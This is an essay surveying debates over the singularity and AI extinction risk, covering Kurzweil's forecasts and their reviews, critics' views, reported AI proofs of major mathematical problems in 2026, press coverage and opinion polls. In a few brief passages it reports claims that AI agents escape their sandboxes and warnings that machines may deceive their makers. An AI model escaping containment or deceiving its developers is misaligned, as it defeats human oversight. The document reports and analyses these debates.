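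On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta, where LeCun worked, had signed. In 2009 the AAAI panel had proposed reassuring the public that such outcomes were unlikely.

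The May statement was a single sentence, short enough for people with very different forecasts to sign, and it asked for no action from the heads of the big laboratories. They had not signed an open letter in March that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

Some critics questioned the motives behind the warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had written that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for someone in Sam Altman's position. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz asked who was funding the campaign. He suspected that executives wanted regulation they could help write, as Facebook had. That suspicion is reasonable about companies, but it explains little about Hinton, who had just left his job at one.

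Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that people using AI recklessly or maliciously would do serious harm long before any machine acted on its own. They also argued that the executives should shut down their data centres and hand them to governments if they believed that the next few models might kill everyone. If the executives instead thought the danger was distant and depended on an unforeseeable scientific advance, then the harms AI was already doing were more urgent.

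The dilemma is awkward for anyone who signed and kept building AI. It is less awkward for Bengio, who expected human-level AI within 5 to 20 years and no longer thought it required an unforeseeable advance. Even a danger ten years away can be urgent if the precautions take that long.

Some of the disagreement came from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio had founded. Two of its members, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, and their co-authors objected in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* to putting a rogue superintelligence ahead of more immediate harms. DeepLearning.AI, Andrew Ng's teaching company, published a letter titled *Existential Risk?*, whose author respected many of the signatories but could not see how AI would cause extinction.

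### Aaronson on being wrong

In 2008 Scott Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take centuries or millennia. He repeated the guess in a 2009 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, saying that his uncertainty was "in the exponent", meaning that he could not even say how many digits the number of years would have. After people dug up the recording in 2023, Aaronson agreed in *On being wrong about AI* that he had been wrong and asked what he should have done differently.

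Aaronson offered some defence of his earlier scepticism. Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a key insight, and had not foreseen that ordinary neural networks would keep improving as they grew. Kurzweil had foreseen the improvement, but gave such precise dates for everything that Aaronson assumed he had no sound method. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that would have led to the right answer. Experts in the comments agreed. One, signing as the learning theorist Misha Belkin, wrote that the theory of the time had implied such progress was impossible with any method then in sight.

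During the pandemic, Aaronson saw what GPT-3 could do and changed his mind. He took a temporary post at OpenAI to work on safety. He later decided that he had demanded evidence only from people who predicted dramatic change, and not from those who predicted little change. Saying "nobody knows" had become a polite way of assuming that nothing much would happen. The same lesson applies to people who now say that nobody knows whether AI will be safe and then carry on as if it will.

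Aaronson did not adopt Yudkowsky's view of the danger. He had already explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he was not fully persuaded by the story in which a misaligned machine kills everyone with nanobots. He put the chance of something like it at 2%, and joked that he had taken the geometric mean of the 50% that his most worried friends thought sane and the 0.1% that everyone else did, so that both groups would sneer at him. He thought a catastrophe in which AI played some part was much more likely.

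A comment signed by Peter Norvig, Kurzweil's former colleague at Google, described some of Kurzweil's forecasts as wildly optimistic and poorly argued. But Norvig wrote that Kurzweil's past predictions had turned out better than his own, and that he found himself leaning "more towards Ray's side".

### Reviews of the sequel

Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer* in June 2024, when its readers had been talking to chatbots for a year and a half. Two magazines that advise booksellers and librarians reviewed both this book and its 2005 predecessor, *The Singularity Is Near*, so their verdicts can be compared.

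In 2005 the Publishers Weekly reviewer of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* called him "a true scientist" and was struck by how "downright plausible" his vision seemed. In 2024 the magazine's reviewer of the sequel complained that Kurzweil offered mostly his own confidence as evidence, gave little detail about how medical nanorobots would work, and had written "more speculation than science". Kirkus Reviews gave both books a star but became more receptive to his predictions. Its review of the first book described the idea as "almost an article of faith in techie circles". Its 2024 reviewer thought Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 now seemed "plausible, if not inevitable", though connecting brains to the cloud still sounded fanciful.

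The two magazines disagreed less than their verdicts suggest, because one reviewer was writing mainly about nanorobots and the other about computers. Longer reviews followed the same pattern. In 2005 the Financial Times reviewer had dismissed the singularity as "singularly unhelpful" to ordinary mortals, in a piece that the Los Angeles Times reprinted as *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. But in 2024 hardly anyone mocked the predictions about AI. Nathaniel Rich wrote in the New York Times that a machine able to pass for human by 2029 might now seem a conservative forecast, and joked only about the "blood robots". Picciano's *New Book* reproduces his review in full.

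At the South by Southwest festival that year, someone asked Kurzweil whether anyone in the audience would live for 500 years. "Absolutely," he said, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an account that shares its title with Dario Amodei's essay.

The science writer Sam Kean made the best case against Kurzweil's predictions about the body in The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*. "There's no Moore's Law for tomatoes," he wrote. However fast farmers process information, a plant takes time to grow, and a drug that looks good on a computer still needs testing in living creatures. Kean also used one of Kurzweil's own examples, IBM's Watson program, against him. When Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it correctly named the European Parliament as a body with 736 elected members, but its third guess was "universal suffrage". Kean asked why wiring a brain to a machine that reaches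 answers so differently from us would produce anything but a jumble. He admitted that his review might look silly in the late 2030s.

By 2024 more critics were asking who would own the technology Kurzweil predicted and whether they would want to live in his future, whereas in 2005 they had mostly asked whether it could happen. In The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, the critic granted that many of his long-range claims about computing had proved almost exactly right. But the critic objected that Kurzweil hardly seemed to suspect that governments and companies might use such machines to entrench their own power, and that he described growing inequality as a misleading perception. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, also found the book too idealistic about ethics and society. A review excerpted by Book Marks called the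 book "disjointed and occasionally delusional".

### Those who did not come round

John Horgan, who had called the movement a cult in 2010, wrote in October 2025 that he used to think it was funny, "but now it scares me". He was afraid of the believers rather than of a superintelligence, and he gave two reasons in *The Singularity Cult* (Horgan, 2025), ChatGPT and Donald Trump. The chatbot had surprised him, and he expected it to outlast any financial crash. Meanwhile, some of the world's richest men had come to believe in versions of the singularity and had grown close to Trump, who was cutting AI regulation.

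His view of the science had not changed. At a conference in 2008 he told Kurzweil's admirers that researchers had made little headway against cancer or schizophrenia and could not explain how brains produce minds. He repeated all three points in 2025. His case was stronger on schizophrenia and consciousness than on cancer, where he was too harsh, since drugs that turn the immune system against tumours have given some patients with advanced melanoma many extra years.

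Horgan relied on *More Everything Forever* (2025) by Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics. Becker asks whether superintelligence, immortality and the settlement of space are possible, and why billionaires want them. He argues that together they promise endless growth, which suits people who are already rich. At Horgan's college, Becker played a clip of Altman saying that climate change would not be a particularly difficult problem for a powerful superintelligence. Horgan replied that AI's data centres were making climate change worse. People can use the promise of a future machine that will fix everything to excuse almost any damage done while building it, which is a good reason to distrust the promise but does not show that nobody can build the machine.

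Emily Bender, a linguist who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots", and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in the same year. They regard "AI" as a marketing label for a mixture of unrelated technologies. In their view, a chatbot produces likely sequences of words and its readers supply the meaning, as people do with any fluent language. They think that people who predict doom or paradise are both advertising the product, while employers use it to make work worse and cheaper. Their account of readers is persuasive when the only evidence of intelligence is that the text sounds intelligent. It explains, for instance, how a lonely user can come to see a program as a friend. It is much less persuasive when people can check whether a program's answer is correct.

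Arvind Narayanan, one of the three critics of the extinction statement, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI may matter as much as electricity but will spread slowly. Factory owners took decades to benefit from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, slowed by habit, regulation and the need to test it wherever mistakes are dangerous. They think people would have time to adapt and ordinary safeguards would control much of the risk.

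Their case depends less than any of the others on limits to what AI can do. A hospital will not reorganise itself just because a program has proved a theorem. Their argument is weaker about harm, because attackers can use AI whether or not their victims have adopted it. An AI that breaks into computers can do damage long before most businesses have found a use for AI.

Rodney Brooks, still doubtful about most timetables, suspected that other people were hiding their doubts. In his scorecard of technology forecasts, he recalled an acronym he had coined in 2023, FOBAWTPALSL, for the fear of being a wimpy techno-pessimist and looking stupid later. He may be right, though researchers used to have the opposite fear, because for decades those who took superintelligence seriously risked looking like cranks.

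Some critics still complained that predictions of superintelligence distracted from present problems. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reported on a gathering of researchers at which Bengio warned of a future, "three to 10 or 20 years" away, in which machines deceive their makers. The journalist Alex Reisner noticed that Bengio did not mention how fake videos were already affecting public debate. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a talk there called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?"

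### The autumn of 2026

The *Wall Street Journal*'s 2005 reviewer of Kurzweil returned to the subject in February 2026 with *Is The Singularity Here?*, published in Hot Air. At the start of that year, few people outside technology were seriously asking whether the singularity had arrived. By September, Aaronson thought it had.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years earlier, he and other sceptical computer scientists used to say there would be plenty of warning if AI were ever going to take over the world. They said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and pursued strange goals fanatically. AI would also be solving major mathematical problems by then, perhaps even one of the Millennium Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Institute.

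Aaronson wrote that "the wild prophecies have come true". He said AI could now escape from its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and was solving famous mathematical problems. He dated the first signs to AlphaGo, a decade earlier, and said they had grown stronger with language models and coding agents. The pace, he said, had picked up sharply that summer and autumn.

In September an OpenAI model solved the Millennium Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Mathematicians call such a breakdown a singularity. OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing and did not intend to collect the $1 million prize. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, disagreed with OpenAI about who deserved the credit, but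 both sides agreed that the approach came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

On 19 November, someone at dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The next day, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved a generalised form of it, with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

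Aaronson (2026) announced the news in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and had to add a note for readers who missed the irony and accused him of insulting the machines. He pointed out that nobody had yet had to withdraw an AI proof checked in Lean. He expected mathematicians to spend years working out why the theorem is true. His nine-year-old son was not surprised. In the comments, Noah Snyder asked whether a human, Alessandro Masullo, had proved it some months earlier in about 2% as many pages. Another reader wanted cures for diseases instead, because the hypothesis "ain't going to pay the bills".

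Aaronson wrote in September that the singularity "has already started" but was "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still unloaded his own dishwasher. He no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem, and he did not know what to tell his students about their careers. He conceded that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes, but insisted that the outcome was still enormously uncertain. His claim is plausible if "singularity" means what Good and Vinge meant, machines taking over the work of discovery, but the merging of people with machines that Kurzweil described has not started.

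### Whether sceptics moved the bar

Aaronson also accused other sceptics of playing a "shell game". By his account, whenever AI does something they had said would impress them, they reply that of course it can do that, then name something it has not done yet.

It can be reasonable to revise a test after a machine passes it. When Deep Blue won at chess, Hofstadter rightly concluded that chess requires less general intelligence than he had thought. But it is a mistake to revise the test every time and never revise the forecast. Suppose a sceptic in 2006 gave a 5% chance that machines would surpass people within his lifetime. He thought AI was 90% likely to solve a Millennium Problem first if machines were going to surpass people, and only 5% likely to ever solve one if they were not. Once AI has solved one, he should raise his forecast from 5% to 49% to be consistent with those estimates. He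 can stay at 5% only by deciding that the solution was equally likely either way, which contradicts them.

Aaronson named no one who had done this, and the charge is hard to prove because few prominent sceptics wrote down what would convince them. The AAAI panel of 2009 set no test. John Holland came closest to setting one in 2000, when he said that faster computers alone would not master Go and that progress would require a theory of intelligence. He died in 2015, the year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

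Mark Srednicki proposed a clear test in a comment under Aaronson's 2023 essay. He wrote that he saw no sign of human-level AI, and that he would look for a program that could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem from elementary facts alone. Mathematicians first proved the theorem in 1896, and it is a much weaker statement about the primes than the Riemann hypothesis. The proofs of 2026 do not strictly meet his condition, because the models had learned from the mathematical literature. But he also complained that ChatGPT could not multiply, and a reader of his comment would hardly have expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved within three years.

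In 2023, many of Aaronson's colleagues told him that language models would soon run out of text to learn from and stop improving, and that they would never be creative enough to produce fundamentally new ideas, as people can. The first prediction was wrong. The second is harder to judge, because the Navier–Stokes proof built on an approach that humans had devised. But human mathematicians also build on one another's approaches, and nobody concludes that they are only rearranging old ideas.

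The charge does not apply to critics who had always asked for something else. Horgan wanted progress against cancer and mental illness in 2008 and still wanted it in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on how fast institutions change, so a proof does not change their forecast.

A few people avoided the problem by betting. One regular reader of Aaronson's blog had bet another a penny that someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027. When the proof appeared, he wrote in to say that he had won and that his opponent could keep the penny.

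## Press coverage and public opinion

Most people have come across these predictions in newspapers, magazines and online clips rather than in Kurzweil's books. Journalists have usually covered them in profiles of an eccentric, countdowns to a predicted date, or warnings illustrated with killer robots. Polls show that Americans have grown more worried about AI since 2022. But pollsters mostly ask about how fast it is advancing, its effect on jobs or its place in daily life, and much less often about superintelligence or living for centuries.

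### Eccentrics, countdowns and robots

Writers track how many pills Kurzweil takes. He once took more than 200 a day, and *Longevity Escape Velocity*, a newsletter essay, reports that he told the podcaster Joe Rogan he was down to about 80. Writers also remark on Aubrey de Grey's beard, which The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) describes as "the size of a beagle".

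Finkel (2010) opened *Life Begins at 140*, a profile for *GQ*, by asking whether de Grey was "full of shit", then suggested that this might be the most important question in human history. Editors can see the appeal of an approach that lets the writer laugh at de Grey and still promise readers something enormous if he turns out to be right. Details such as the pills and the beard have no bearing on whether he is right.

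As Kurzweil has aged, his profiles have also begun to raise the question of whether he will live to see his predictions come true. The New York Times' *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With A.I* (2024) gave his age as 76 and added, "His margin of error is shrinking." Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025) called his goal of never dying far-fetched, but told listeners that many of his wild predictions come true.

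In November 2026 a Croatian newspaper reprinted a *Popular Mechanics* article by Orf (2026) under the title *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* ("Humans will reach the singularity within 19 years"). The 19 years run from 2026 to 2045, the date Kurzweil forecast in 2005, so newspapers can update the countdown and report the same forecast as news every year. According to the article, Kurzweil expects human-level AI once computers perform a trillion operations a second, which is 20,000 times fewer than he estimated for the brain. Orf concludes that nothing so far contradicts Kurzweil's prediction of a turning point at the end of this decade, which is fair about AI but not about the merger with machines in the headline.

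News stories about dangerous AI have often come with a picture of the metal skeleton from the *Terminator* films. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the Puerto Rico meeting, complained that such pictures make people fear a robot that turns conscious and evil. He and Nick Bostrom worried about a machine that could be dangerous without a body or malice. When Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain for *"Scary Robots"* (2019), about a quarter described AI as robots.

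### Time's cover

Time put the prediction on the cover of its 21 February 2011 issue, with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". On the contents page, the magazine wrote, "We're fast approaching the moment when humans and machines merge."

The cover headline gave a single date for two of Kurzweil's forecasts. He had predicted the Singularity for 2045, but he expected medicine to outpace ageing much sooner. In a 2006 essay for Scientific American, he had written that this would happen "within 15 years", or by about 2021.

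Lev Grossman's article was more favorable to Kurzweil than most scientists' reviews had been. It began with Kurzweil's television appearance at 17 and went on to his growth curves. The Foresight Institute, which welcomed the coverage, quoted Grossman's judgement that the Singularity was "not a fringe idea" and was no more science fiction than a weather forecast. That comparison is too generous, because nobody had yet scored Kurzweil's predictions independently. Meteorologists learn within days whether they were right, and each new forecast draws on thousands of such checks.

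Grossman did report the main objection. In the part of his article that a blogger reposted as *2045* (2012), Kurzweil says his critics usually accuse him of underestimating how hard it is to reverse-engineer the brain, and replies that they underestimate exponential growth. Eight months after Grossman's article, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made the critics' case at length in a magazine with far fewer readers.

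Other journalists treated the cover as news. Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* noted that Time had used it on every edition worldwide and called it the most mainstream endorsement of the idea so far. The nearest precedent was a line on *GQ*'s cover in December 2009, under a picture of Rihanna. Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* recounted how its writer saw the issue in an airport in Puerto Rico and was "mildly startled" to find the subject in "stodgy old Time". He joked that the idea had either become mainstream or jumped the shark. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* reduced the article to its five most extreme predictions and warned that humans might be obsolete by 2045. At the end of the year, Time listed the story among its most emailed and most retweeted, and the cover among those that drew the most letters.

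An unrelated Indian magazine of the same name ran a similar cover story in July 2026. The Week's *The quest for immortality* (2026) begins with the Chinese emperor Qin Shi Huang's search for an elixir, then covers experiments on rats and worms and the billionaires who now fund research. It focuses mainly on biologists and their backers, whereas Time's story centred on Kurzweil's curves.

### Counting the coverage

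Studies of large samples of AI coverage have found it more optimistic than the *Terminator* pictures suggest. The best known is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the 2009 AAAI panel. They collected about 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI from the *New York Times* between 1986 and 2016, and paid online workers to rate each one's optimism and identify its subject.

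One newspaper's coverage of AI rose steeply after 2009. Throughout the thirty years studied, optimistic paragraphs outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, but the share of coverage expressing fear of losing control of AI roughly tripled from the 1980s to the end of the period. One newspaper cannot represent the press as a whole, and ratings of tone do not show whether reporters checked the claims they printed.

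*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of Oxford, examined 760 articles that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of that year. Nearly 60% were about a company's products, announcements or plans. A third of the people quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) used software to analyse more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 articles published on popular English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, media attention to AI rose tenfold, and journalists turned more often to experts and politicians and wrote more about danger. The sample ends in mid-2023, just as the extinction statement appeared, so it doesn't cover later changes.

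### How the 2032 forecast spread

In an October 2025 lecture at MIT, where he was receiving an alumni award, Ray Kurzweil predicted that medical progress would offset ageing by roughly 2032. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* quotes him as saying that "you'll get back an entire year from scientific progress" for each year lived. He added that this would start with the people most diligent about their health, but most later coverage left out this condition.

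The following June, a clip of Kurzweil making the forecast spread around the world, as Hopewell reported. On 18 June a blogger posted *AI generates youth* (2026), which begins "This is WILD!" and tells readers to save it. The same day, The News International in Pakistan published *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026). Both say, in identical words, that after 2032 "you actively get younger every year". One may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third post. The blog post ends with a note calling the date optimistic, but the Pakistani report says that "we have entered an era where aging can be controlled". Its evidence is a planned trial in people with damaged optic nerves, experiments on animals, and a company's prototype drug that works on cells.

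Business Today (2026) covered the story in India two days later, and Gefen covered it in Israel in early July. That week the Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty ran it under the headline "Victory over death". The forecast reappeared in October on the Russian technology site SecurityLab and in Azerbaijan's Zerkalo, and in late November on Ukraine's 24 Канал.

| Date in 2026 | Report | Country | Scientists' doubts |
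|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The News International | Pakistan | None |
| 20 June | Business Today | India | "Many scientists", unnamed |
| 22 June | Hopewell | Australia | Three scientists named, no new quotations |
| 4 July | Gefen | Israel | "Skeptics", unnamed |
| 6 October | SecurityLab | Russia | Nobody quoted, but a study cited |
| 27 November | 24 Канал | Ukraine | S. Jay Olshansky, quoted from another magazine |

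None of these six writers quoted a scientist they had interviewed themselves. Olshansky's description of escape velocity as "voodoo demography" came from *Popular Mechanics*. SecurityLab's writer quoted no one but did better than most, calling the date a personal estimate and pointing out that drugs to clear ageing cells have not yet been shown to lengthen human lives. Gefen explained the sceptics' reasons at some length, giving readers a fair idea of the dispute but not of who was involved.

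The details changed as the story spread. In June, the claim was that medicine was already giving people back five months for each year they lived, and by November the figure was four months. The Ukrainian report gives the year as 2029, in a quotation nearly identical to one from a March 2024 festival that appears in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Its writer presented the date as new, although Kurzweil had already changed it.

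The most useful fact the reports could have included is that Kurzweil's predicted date has moved. In 2006 he expected the threshold by about 2021. In March 2024 he expected it by 2029. *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (Kurzweil, 2024), an extract from his book that Fortune printed that June, put it at around 2030, and by October 2025 his date was 2032. The date moved three years later in those last nineteen months, so the threshold was further away at the end of them than at the start. Hopewell mentioned the shift from 2030 to 2032, but none of the six reports mentioned the 2021 date.

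Several press reports cited Kurzweil's forecasting record. Business Today wrote that it "sets Kurzweil apart from many futurists", and the summary of Gefen's Hebrew version suggested that, given his past forecasts, people should perhaps not ignore this one. Hopewell and Gefen both warned that his successes are mostly in computing and that his medical predictions have tended to be too early.

### Who would want it

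Most Americans have said they would not want to live much longer, at least when good health isn't guaranteed. In spring 2013 the Pew Research Center telephoned 2,012 adults for *Living to 120 and Beyond*. Interviewers described medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120, then asked respondents whether they would want them. Of those surveyed, 56% said no and 38% said yes, though 68% thought most other people would say yes. About half expected the treatments to be bad for society, and the typical respondent wanted to live to 90. Two years after Time's cover, 54% had heard nothing about the idea.

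More people say they want to live to 120 when they are promised good health. In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016), Donner and colleagues asked 1,000 people how long they would like to live if they were guaranteed to stay mentally and physically healthy. About 80% chose 120 or more. Some of the gap between this figure and Pew's 38% may come from different samples and from the list of ages that people could pick. But Pew's question left respondents to imagine their own condition at 115, and many probably pictured thirty extra years of poor health. De Grey and Kurzweil have always said they are promising longer healthy lives. Neither can guarantee this, so Donner's figure is a better measure of how much the promise appeals to people than of what they would do with a real drug.

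Living forever is less popular. Barnett and Helphrey (2021) asked 911 adults whether they would take a treatment that would let them live indefinitely. A third said they would, 42% said they would not, and a quarter were unsure. Because these researchers asked different questions, their results cannot show whether Americans want longer lives more than they used to.

The Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo has run most of the few experiments on attitudes to mind uploading. He and his colleagues (2018) gave volunteers a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that copy his brain into a computer, one cell at a time, until his body drops to the floor and he wakes up inside the computer. The volunteers then said how strongly they condemned what he had done. Across several studies with a total of 952 participants, people who knew a lot of science fiction disapproved less,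 and people who were easily disgusted, particularly about sex, disapproved more.

The link with disgust is surprising because nothing in the story is dirty. It suggests that many people react to uploading as a violation of the body before they think about whether the copy is the same man. The volunteers were judging a stranger in a story, so the studies do not show how many people would upload themselves. People who like science fiction may also have other traits that explain the difference.

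### Fear of superintelligence

The share of people who say they fear that AI will wipe out humanity depends heavily on the question. In April 2023 YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. That spring the research group Rethink Priorities gave about 2,400 Americans a list of possible causes of extinction and asked which was the most likely. 4% chose AI, and 42% chose nuclear war.

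Both results can be accurate, because a person can worry about several disasters and think AI the least likely of them. YouGov's question names one danger, so people can easily say they are concerned about it, whereas with the list they have to compare several. Quoting only the 46% makes the public look preoccupied with the danger from AI, and quoting only the 4% makes it look indifferent.

Few pollsters have asked whether anyone should build superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked 2,000 American adults about this that autumn. Nearly three-quarters wanted advanced AI to be developed slowly under heavy regulation, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause in development until the technology is proved safe. Most still expected someone to build superhuman AI. Respondents ranked technology companies fourth among those who should decide about it, behind international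 scientific bodies, government regulators and independent scientific organisations.

The institute campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and its wording may favor them. "Until it is proved safe" is an easy condition to accept because it does not mention the possible downsides of a pause, such as delayed medicines or a lead for China. Support would probably fall if the question mentioned them. Even so, the majority is too large for wording alone to explain, and it fits what pollsters with less stake in the issue have found.

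Several polls asked about the speed of AI development in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said "too quickly", 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. YouGov (2026) reports an early May poll in which 71% said AI was moving too fast. When a poll at the end of the month asked a similar question, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said the same. An AP-NORC poll in October also found that most adults think AI is developing too fast.

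This is an unusual degree of agreement between the parties, but it is weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence, because they may want AI to slow down out of concern for their jobs or privacy. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and majorities in Pew's survey thought it would put their personal information at risk.

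Young people's views of AI look different depending on what a poll asks. In YouGov's poll, adults under 45 were more likely than older ones to be content with the pace, by 28% to 18%. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults in February and March about AI's impact, those under 30 were the most negative. Only 9% of them thought it positive and 53% thought it negative, compared with 21% and 32% of people over 65. The under-30 group had only 222 people, so its figures could be off by six or seven points, but that is smaller than the gaps between the two groups. Young people may be used to fast technological change and still expect to bear its harms.

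### Opinion since ChatGPT

Pew has asked people since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned, and the answers are the clearest sign that opinion moved. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38% were more concerned than excited. That share rose to 52% by August 2023 and was 50% in June 2025. Nearly all of the change came while people were first trying chatbots and reading about Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement, so the polls cannot show how much of it was due to the chatbots and how much to the news coverage.

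The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that American adults see both risks and benefits in AI, much as they did in its 2022 survey. It also found that AI is not a polarised issue, though the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

Quinnipiac found that Americans used AI more in March 2026 than a year earlier but thought worse of it. They also felt no better informed, with 45% saying they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2026, trend tables). In Annenberg's survey, 34% of heavy users were negative about AI, compared with 46% of people who do not use it at all, but pessimists outnumbered optimists even among heavy users. The difference does not show that using AI improves people's opinion of it, because people who like a product tend to use it more.

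AI specialists are far more hopeful about AI than the public. In 2024 Pew put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts drawn from authors and speakers at AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% thought AI would be good for the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts were also more likely to expect to benefit personally, by 76% to 24%. They know more about the technology, but they also earn their living from it, so the public may be right to expect a smaller share of the gains. The two groups had similar views on regulation, with more than half of each fearing that the government would do too little.

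## Why the claims are mocked and feared

People who laugh at these predictions usually say that believers have put a computer in God's place or cannot face dying. Believers say that scientists scoff to protect their reputations. In his 2011 *Time* article, Lev Grossman suggested a simpler reason for the scoffing, an "intellectual gag reflex" at any idea involving "super-intelligent immortal cyborgs". Most of the evidence for such claims about motives is anecdotal, but researchers have tested the claim that forecasters choose dates that would save their own lives.

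### The likeness to religion

One long-running joke calls the singularity the "rapture of the nerds". Many American evangelicals expect a Rapture in which Jesus lifts the faithful to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod used an early version of the joke, "the rapture for nerds", and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross later made it the title of a novel. John Horgan quoted MacLeod in 2008 while calling the singularity a religious rather than a scientific vision.

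Robert Geraci, who studies religion, made a serious comparison between these predictions and religious visions of the apocalypse in a 2008 article, "Apocalyptic AI". He wrote that Moravec and Kurzweil imagine a "fantastic paradise" in which robots and AI improve the world. An essay from the Social Science Research Council describes a parallel story in which the body is imperfect and bound to die, but technology will prolong its life and then free the mind from it. A period of upheaval comes first, as a necessary step towards a new Eden.

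Kurzweil has said much that critics can use against him. He called the Singularity humanity's "destiny", and he expects intelligence to spread from Earth and "saturate" the universe. When a documentary-maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Fisher and Severini, who report the exchange, cite half a dozen works that accuse him of making religious arguments, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

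In the 2013 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors called belief in the singularity "fideistic", meaning that people hold it on faith. Eden, who co-edited the book, groups them with Diane Proudfoot among the critics who regard the singularity as a religious idea. Believers can answer this charge with evidence. Kurzweil always gave reasons, though critics found serious faults in them. The case for superhuman machines now rests largely on what AI systems can do, and people can check some of those results, such as proofs, for themselves. The case for mind uploading has gained much less evidence.

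An idea that resembles religion can still be true. For centuries people prayed for an end to smallpox, and vaccination eventually eradicated it. The resemblance shows at most that some people would believe the idea without good evidence, so their confidence should count for little.

The comparison also explains some believers poorly. If people adopted the idea for comfort, they should drop it when it stops being comforting. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of superintelligence. Within eight months he began to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to making one safe. He still believed in superintelligence after the idea stopped comforting him. Geoffrey Hinton, another believer, never promised that it would bring paradise.

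Religions have hells as well as heavens, but if hope and terror both count as religious, so does almost any forecast of great change. Warnings about climate change also describe a guilty humanity, a coming catastrophe and a last chance to repent, and they are still right that the planet is warming. The comparison with religion fits uploading best, because in uploading something very like a soul leaves the body and lives for ever.

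### Guarding the field's good name

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for how scientists separate science from what they regard as non-science. This can protect the public from quacks, but it also protects the scientists' own authority, jobs and funding. AI researchers had reason to worry about losing these after their field had failed for decades to keep its promises, and gerontologists had similar fears about Aubrey de Grey.

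Yampolskiy quotes a summary of the 2009 AAAI panel in which a "panel of experts" doubts "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The summary separates the two sides by occupation before giving any argument. It also wrongly leaves Good (a statistician), Moravec (a roboticist) and Vinge (a computer scientist) out of the experts.

Yampolskiy also gives the most direct evidence about money. After the publication of a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted its writers, worried that it could harm the field's development and funding. This is an anecdote from one side of the dispute, and Yampolskiy does not say who the researchers were or how many there were.

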